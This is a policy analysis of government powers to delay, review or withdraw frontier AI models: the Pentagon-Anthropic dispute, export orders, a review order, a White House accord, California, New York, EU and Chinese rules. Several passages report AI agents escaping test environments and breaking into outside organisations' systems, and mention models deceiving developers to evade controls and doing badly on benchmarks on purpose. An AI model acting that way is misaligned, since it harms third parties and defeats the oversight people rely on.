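Unlike the other powers described here, the Defense Production Act lets a president make companies supply things. President Biden used it to require companies to report on large training runs, which none of the other powers has been used to do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the act to make Anthropic provide Claude to the Pentagon without the company's restrictions.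 Neither use would have kept a model off the market. Requiring companies to wait for permission would go much further than requiring them to report.

### Procurement bans and the "supply chain risk" label

The government can also refuse to buy a model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far officials can extend that refusal before a court objects.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, he applied the supply chain label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work.

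Hegseth issued a formal supply chain risk determination against Anthropic on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. A company excluded under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

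Anthropic won the broader case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and violated the other statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic had no backdoor into its deployed models and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had called Anthropic a threat but kept seeking a contract with it, writing to the company that "we are very close here".

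Lin found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority with the boycott, which would have forbidden every defence contractor to deal with Anthropic. According to Lawfare's notes, a government lawyer had told her at a hearing that Hegseth had no power beyond the procurement actions covered by the statute. Of her rulings, this one matters most for anyone who wants to use procurement law to restrict a model more widely, because such a boycott could have cut Anthropic off from much of American industry.

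Anthropic lost the narrower case. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion during an active military conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its information systems posed a national security risk.

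On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

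The two decisions are compatible. The D.C. Circuit decided what the Pentagon may keep out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. Lin decided whether officials could go further and punish the company across the government and the defence industry. In both cases the Pentagon was acting as a customer. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld was already in force when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, and it did not prevent the launch. Such an exclusion doesn't make a release unlawful, but it can put financial pressure on a developer. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

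### Which powers could support a lasting licensing system

| Power | Release at home | Release abroad | Internal use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, including "is informed" letters | Foreign persons only, and disputed for remote access | Yes for weights; disputed for remote access | Foreign staff only; strongest for access to weights | Foreign staff who handle the weights or source code |
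| Emergency economic powers | Only dealings with a foreign interest | Possibly, unless the model counts as informational material | No clear basis for domestic staff | No clear basis for domestic training |
| Information technology supply chain order | Foreign technology only | No | Foreign technology only | No clear basis |
| Defense Production Act | Can compel supply; no example of a ban on release | No example of a ban | No example of a ban | Reporting duties |
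| Procurement bans | Government purchases and covered contractors | Government purchases only | No | No |

Of the government's existing powers, export controls come closest to a legal basis for restricting a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could replace private letters with a public rule that requires a licence to send the weights of certain models abroad or give them to foreign staff. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the control list's holding category, 0Y521, once it had worked out which technical features make a model dangerous. Every developer would know the standard in advance, and the rule would rest on the least disputed reading of export law.

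BIS would still have to choose that standard. Hoefer contrasts testing what a model adds to an attacker's existing options with testing whether it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's evidence that eight other models could reproduce the disputed demonstration suggests that Fable 5 might not have been restricted under the first test. The second could cover nearly every frontier model, but it is easier to apply, and Hoefer takes seriously the argument that waiting for proof of added risk could mean acting too late. If BIS used the second test, it would need to explain why it wrote to only one developer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this objection in June, arguing that the government should treat like cases alike.

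Even a well-drafted export rule would require licenses only for foreign access to a model. The export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, so BIS would have to act before a developer published a model's weights.

The June order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect this information. A developer that can check nationality could comply with the same order while still serving its American customers, and its American researchers could keep using the model to build the next one.

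Commerce may not need a firmer legal basis in the short term. HSF Kramer advises companies that negotiating may bring faster results than suing. As long as developers choose to negotiate rather than sue, officials can keep restricting releases under a power that no court has confirmed. A lasting system that required approval for domestic release, internal use or training would need a new statute.

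## Voluntary government review before release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed a milder measure, Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to let the government examine models with strong hacking abilities before they give outside partners access. Participation is voluntary. That summer, however, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, and it became hard to tell whether developers were free to refuse such requests.

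### From the May draft to the June order

The White House began discussing a review with the industry shortly after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the federal drug regulator. But Tech Policy Press noted that the draft that reached Trump in May already ruled out mandatory approval, as did the final order.

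Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. "I didn’t like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The article also mentions reports that several prominent technology executives had objected. Crowell & Moring adds that he feared the draft would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed the revised version in private less than two weeks later.

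*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the draft with the signed order and lists two notable changes, both in the part on reviewing models. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allows up to 30. Trump also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. He never said which aspects of the draft he disliked, but the length of the review is the most likely one, since it directly affects launch dates.

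The timeline of Mythos Preview illustrates the effect of the change. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the limited release followed on 7 April. If the government had received the model on the same day as the staff, a 30-day review would have ended on 26 March without delaying the release, while a 90-day review would have delayed it until late May.

### How the review is meant to work

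The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build the system. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, lead the work. Commerce has only a consulting role, although its testing centre, CAISI, had already examined models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

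| Step | Who decides | Limit set by the order |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for hacking ability | Agencies, using a classified benchmark | No public standard |
| Designation as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | No deadline and no appeal |
| Government access | The developer, which may offer it | Up to 30 days |
| Early access for trusted partners | The developer and the government together | No time limit |
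| General release | The developer | No approval required |

The benchmark is a set of tests, and the agencies decide what result makes a model "covered". Because the tests are secret, a developer can't work out its result in advance, as it could under the compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. But it can ask the government about a model that is still under development, and agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate". The law firm Skadden advises developers to run their own tests of hacking ability and to check whether they have staff with security clearances (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*).

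Only hacking ability brings a model under the order. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that was unusually good at AI research, would not be covered on those grounds. Hacking and AI research abilities probably overlap somewhat, because a model that writes and debugs complex software well is useful for both. But the order doesn't direct anyone to measure how much a model speeds up the development of its successor.

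Under the order, the 30 days run before the developer gives its model to "other trusted partners", although Crowell & Moring describes them as running before the model becomes public. Public release comes after the partner stage, which has no fixed length, so a developer that followed every step could wait much longer than 30 days to sell its model to ordinary customers.

This sequence seems intended more to give defenders a head start than to inspect models for safety. Officials want time to find and fix weaknesses that a new model could exploit, first in government systems and then in critical infrastructure. The order calls for better defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, for places such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing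 patches.

Anthropic had organised something similar on its own in Project Glasswing. The main difference is that officials now help choose the partners, an issue on which they and Anthropic had disagreed. The clearinghouse may matter more than the length of the review, because Anthropic found that its partners could discover flaws faster than they could fix them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the clearinghouse in the next budget year.

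The NSA's role also raises a difficulty because the agency both defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service expects reviewers to examine offensive as well as defensive applications. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with the industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. Because the government is both a reviewer and a prospective user, it has good reason to test carefully, but developers also have reason to care about the terms of access. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, insider threats and use of the model. Even so, the Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

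The order does not call for a pause in training or internal use, so a developer's staff can keep working with a model, including on AI research, while the NSA tests it. If the review delays a launch, it lengthens the period in which only the developer and the government have the model.

### What the clause against licensing protects

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development, publication or release of new models. The White House said in a social media post about the order that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

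Section 3(c) prevents officials from reading a licensing power into the section on model review, but it doesn't remove their powers under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. When Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later, he relied on export law and so did not contradict the text of the order. However, a developer that had read section 3(c) as a general promise against licensing would have had reason to feel misled.

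Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If the NSA designates a model by mistake, or officials keep rejecting a developer's proposed partners, the developer can't sue on the ground that the government broke the order. It would have to show a violation of some other law, as would a customer left off the list.

Crowell & Moring calls Trump's order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market so far, ahead of Biden's. It is more intrusive for companies that take part because it asks for their models, which Biden's order did not. But taking part is voluntary, and the order has no direct legal effect on companies that stay out, whereas Biden's required developers to report to the government.

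### GPT-5.6 and the framework of August

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was an early test of how this would work. The agencies had not finished the framework, so there was no agreed procedure for choosing partners. OpenAI still gave the model only to customers that officials had approved, as the government had requested. AsiaOne reported this alongside the limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which looked much the same to customers.

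The two restrictions had quite different legal bases. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 with a formal order that a customer could challenge in court, as Legion LegalTech did. OpenAI itself restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so a customer that couldn't get the model had no government order to contest, and OpenAI was free to choose its customers anyway. The request achieved much of what an export licence would have, and it also affected American customers, whom the export order had not legally restricted.

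In July, press reports described officials choosing who got access to new models. The White House denied that it approves releases. Both accounts can be accurate if "release" means the decision to launch a model. The order provides for officials to help select trusted partners, and a developer can launch a model without permission while accepting the government's list of early customers. The distinction makes no practical difference to a company that isn't on the list, because it can't use the model until the partner stage ends, and the order sets no deadline for that.

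The agencies completed the framework in August and kept it secret. Classifying the benchmark makes sense because attackers could learn what officials fear most from a published list of hacking tasks, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework, which includes how long each step takes, how officials judge a proposed partner and what a developer can do if it disagrees. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats two developers alike.

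The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. The order didn't require this exclusion, because it defines covered models by their hacking ability, not by how developers distribute them. The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, since developers can't recall published weights. That makes review before release more useful for open-weight models than for models that developers can still withdraw.

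There are practical arguments against reviewing open-weight models. Many of their developers are smaller than OpenAI or based abroad, and a Chinese company such as DeepSeek would be very unlikely to submit a model to the NSA. A review that only American publishers of weights joined would delay them but not their foreign competitors. Still, an American open-weight model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview would pose the problem the order was written to address, and defenders would get no head start.

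### The White House accord

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents from their own testing. A review before release would not have prevented this kind of harm, because it can happen while a model is still being tested.

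On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had submitted models to CAISI, was not among them.

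The companies promised four layers of checks, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking "in unintended ways".
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems.
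- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that problems are fixed.

The accord is broader than the June order because it covers dangers other than hacking and applies during training, before there is a finished model. It could therefore apply to some of the internal work that a review before release misses.

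But the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If it intends to block only the crudest attacks and does so, an auditor could find that the controls work without asking whether they are strong enough. None of the four layers gives the government access to a model or a say in its release, and the reports go to the company's own directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually give auditors firmer criteria to test against.

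The fourth layer, a committee of independent directors, may be the most useful because staff can take safety warnings to it when executives ignore them. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The committee can help only if its directors understand such warnings and are willing to overrule management.

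Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump said that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that skips its audits would break a public promise to the president, its competitors and its customers. It could be embarrassed and might lose goodwill in Washington, but the accord sets no penalty. The pressure to comply therefore depends largely on whether anyone outside the company would find out.

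The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with both views, since it states that turning the promises into law may eventually make sense.

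The accord has no waiting period, and companies kept releasing products. OpenAI presented several, including a personal assistant, on the day of the signing, and Anthropic was selling new Claude models by early October. Where a developer has since restricted a model, the restriction alone doesn't show whether the government asked for it. Anthropic itself chose to hold back Mythos Preview in April, whereas OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Google's limits on Gemini 4 Argon should count as a government restriction only if there is evidence of a similar request.

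### What a refusal could cost

Developers face no penalty for refusing the June review, but Levi and colleagues expect that a company that stays out could find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or be chosen as a trusted partner for other developers' models. Taft adds that participation may become an industry norm and that the classified benchmark could later shape procurement standards. These disadvantages are real but ordinary, since governments often favour suppliers that cooperate. A developer with little federal business could decide to forgo the benefits.

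After the export order and the loss of Fable 5, a developer would now have to take seriously Kessler's warning about companies that ignore the voluntary process. The legal theory behind the order is untested, but even a company that expected to win in court might lose weeks of sales first.

Anthropic has the least freedom of any developer to refuse review. It promised early government access as part of the June settlement, and Lutnick can restore the licence requirement if it breaks its commitments. Anthropic must now submit its most capable models for review to stay on the market, regardless of what the June order says about consent.

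The position of other developers is less certain. The clearest evidence would be what happened to a company that refused a review and then released its model. Fable 5 is a poor example because Anthropic launched it before the framework existed, and the dispute that followed was not about refusing a review.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6 also has more than one possible explanation. The company may have agreed that defenders should have the model first, as Anthropic had concluded about Mythos Preview without being asked, or it may have wanted to avoid being treated as Anthropic was. Probably both played a part, but the outcome doesn't show how much each mattered. "Voluntary" accurately describes the order's legal effect, but it omits the threat that large developers faced after June, which officials themselves have mentioned.

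### Speed against published rules

The best argument for an informal system is that the government was able to set one up quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Trump signed the order in June and the agencies finished the framework in August. An ordinary rulemaking would have needed public notice and comment, and a statute would have needed a majority in Congress. The agencies can also change the benchmark as models improve, whereas a threshold written into law might be out of date within a year.

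One advantage of voluntary review is that a developer that trusts the reviewers may show them unfinished models and explain known weaknesses, while one that faces a possible veto has reason to disclose only what the law requires. Voluntary review can still follow an established process. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models on a voluntary basis, and Levi and colleagues regard its role as more institutionalised than the American one.

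Most of the weaknesses come from the same features. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly or if a review is too short to find the risks. Only the government and the developers involved can tell whether any of this has happened. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a bank or a software company, and officials who help choose the recipients can reward friends or punish critics without issuing an order that a court could examine. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation in the Pentagon dispute suggests that this concern is plausible.

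The agencies could fix much of this without slowing the process or revealing the tests. They could publish the kinds of ability that lead to designation, the criteria for trusted partners and a deadline for each step. They could also give developers written reasons, classified where necessary, and a quick appeal to an official who did not make the original decision.

A deadline for the partner stage would be the most valuable of these changes. Trump cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 to protect American competitiveness, but he set no limit on how long a model may stay with selected partners afterwards. That stage could easily delay general release for longer than the review does.

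## State, European and Chinese laws that can delay or withdraw a model

China is the only major jurisdiction that requires approval before a company offers a chatbot to the public. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model after launch and fine it for refusing. California's and New York's frontier AI laws mainly require developers to provide information, and give no official the power to block a release. The regulators in Europe and South Korea that have taken chatbots off the market did so under privacy law.

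| Law | Approval before release | Withdrawal after release | Internal use | AI R&D automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Risk assessments and confidential summaries | Not named |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Much the same as California | Not named |
| EU AI Act | No | The Commission can request it, backed by fines | Disputed | Named as a source of risk in the code of practice |
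| China's generative AI rules | Yes, for services to the public | Yes | Exempt | No test for it |
| EU data protection law | No | Regulators can stop the use of personal data | Only where it involves personal data | Not named |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though an efficiently trained model could fall below that threshold. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they measure and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model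 helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the model's release. No official has to read the report first, so the requirement could delay a launch only by the time it takes to write the report.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. A developer that promises in its framework not to release a model above some level of risk can therefore be sued if it releases one, which is the closest SB 53 comes to restraining a release. But the developer writes the promise and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small for a company of this size.

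California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, because most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If one of the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so without hurting or deceiving anyone, its developer might have had no duty to report it to the state.

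SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and normally to send the state a summary every three months. They must also review their safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 doesn't define "extensively" and gives the state no independent way to check the summaries. A developer could also fine-tune an internal model every day, making it much more capable by the next summary than when it was assessed. Employees who work on these risks may be a better source of information, since SB 53 protects them if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

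The statute does not mention the use of AI in AI research. A developer whose internal model doubled the speed of its research would have to address this only if it thought the speedup could contribute to one of the listed catastrophes.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter in the form legislators passed in June 2025. It prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have needed prior approval, but the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according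 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. Kwon and Casper note that the state will learn from these statements who the large developers are, but not which models they use internally. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules, so it could, for example, define "extensive" internal use without a new statute.

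### The European power to recall a model

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. Developers must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to sell it.

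The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the EU published amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which caused some confusion about what had been delayed. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which concern particular uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028. The enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including the power to recall a model, took effect on schedule.

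*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the European Commission's AI Office is meant to use in sequence. The Office can demand documents, then run its own tests on the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and finally require changes or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

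The European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of the recall power, lets the Commission "request" these measures "where necessary and appropriate". Talks with the developer are optional, and the Commission needs a prior evaluation only to order a developer to reduce a systemic risk. On paper, the Commission could therefore request a recall quickly. A developer that refused would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the fine could exceed €9 billion.

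The Commission is likely to move much more slowly than the US Commerce Department did in June. Its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical talks with developers the "first tool of choice". Christoph also considers the AI Office badly understaffed. He compares its situation to the Commission's early enforcement of its law on online platforms, which led to several investigations but no fines in the first year.

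Even so, the new powers have changed the Commission's bargaining position. It had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Their subjects include how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' advice (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*).

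On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No recall is known to have followed by early December. A recall would apply only to the European market, so an American developer could still sell the model elsewhere and use it in its own research.

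### Whether European law covers testing and internal use

Regnier was answering a question about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient.

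Some lawyers told reporters that the Act could not apply to these incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission reasonably replies that developers of models covered by the Act must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. This argument is strongest if the model in an incident was already on the European market or entered it later, and weakest for an experimental model that never did.

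It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds several ways it could. The rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer places one "on the market", which seems to exclude internal use. But the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union", and one of its recitals treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market. A company that gives a model tools and access to the company's own code has arguably built such a system.

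The words "in the Union" limit this argument, because most leading developers do their research in the United States. Pistillo also considers a provision on systems whose output reaches the Union. If an internal model in San Francisco helps design a product later sold in Paris, the product might count as the model's output, but this reading is untested. A separate exemption covers systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not protect a company that uses AI to speed up the development of commercial models.

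The EU's code of practice comes closest to addressing self-improvement. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. The code lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This promise could require them to stop before release, and neither American state has a similar rule. But developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and they owe the Commission a detailed report only when they place a model on the market.

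### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Before offering the public a service that can influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The process is officially a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence because the company cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing.

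The company submits its assessment along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. The provincial office reviews these materials and may test the model itself before passing the case to the national regulator. This commonly takes several months. The Interim Measures set no deadline for approval, so a company can't plan a launch date with much confidence.

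A technical document from February 2024 set out what the assessment should contain. It lists 31 risks, starting with political content such as incitement to subvert state power, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. The company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit discourages developers from passing by making the model refuse everything.

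By the end of March 2025, China's regulator had accepted 346 services. Many were specialised products, so the total is a poor guide to how many frontier models China has approved. It does show that a government can approve hundreds of AI services without halting its industry. But checking a chatbot's answers for forbidden content is much easier than finding out whether a model can hack a power grid or deceive its developer, so a licensing system for those dangers would need different tests and probably more time.

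The 2024 document urges companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but sets no threshold for passing or failing a model on these abilities. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer waiting for approval to release a model can therefore use it to build the next one.

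After launch, the regulator can order a company to correct or suspend a service. It can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

### ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025

On 30 March 2023, months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data while it investigated. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy the next day and restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

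The same authority acted even faster against DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. It asked for information on 28 January and ordered a block two days later, after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The order had no end date. South Korea's privacy regulator took a milder approach. People who already had the app could keep using it, while new downloads stopped on 15 February and resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had changed its privacy practices.

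Privacy regulators could act within days because privacy law already gave them emergency powers and they didn't have to prove a model was dangerous. This also limits what it can do about frontier AI. OpenAI got ChatGPT back online by changing how it handled data, without making the model less capable. The measures against DeepSeek restricted its chatbot but not the published weights of R1. Neither authority tried to restrict the companies' research on later models.

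### The dispute over federal override

US state AI laws may not last. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The administration planned to sue states and reduce their federal broadband funding. Hochul still signed New York's law eight days later. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so a lasting override would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

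In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal AI law. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois while still letting state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and manage the risks of internal use, much as in California, and could face penalties of up to $1 million per day.

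OpenAI favours a single federal standard and argues that differing state laws use up resources that companies could spend on safety. Anthropic opposes an override unless the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) describes both positions. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

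The patchwork argument is weak for existing frontier laws, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. It is stronger against future state laws, and Carson is right to object to those, because a developer can't easily train one model to satisfy several conflicting rules. The daily penalty suggests that the federal version of the existing duties could be tougher than the state versions.

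The draft's distinction between development and deployment is important for self-improving AI. States could still try to regulate the release of models, but a law that required approval for training runs or limited the computing power used for research would almost certainly count as regulating development. Rules on internal use could count as regulating either development or deployment. If Congress had passed the draft in 2026, the override would have lasted until 2029, past OpenAI's March 2028 target for a "true automated AI researcher".

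## How fear of self-improving AI leads to government action

Trump's June 2026 order on pre-release review concerned hacking, and Lutnick's export order that month cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain Anthropic's models. The US government based neither order on fear of self-improving AI. The European Union's code of practice already listed the automation of AI research as one of several sources of systemic risk. The clearest case of a government giving self-improvement as its main reason to act came on 30 November, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep people in control of AI. By then, AI companies and their employees had been warning the public for six months.

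### Anthropic's report in June

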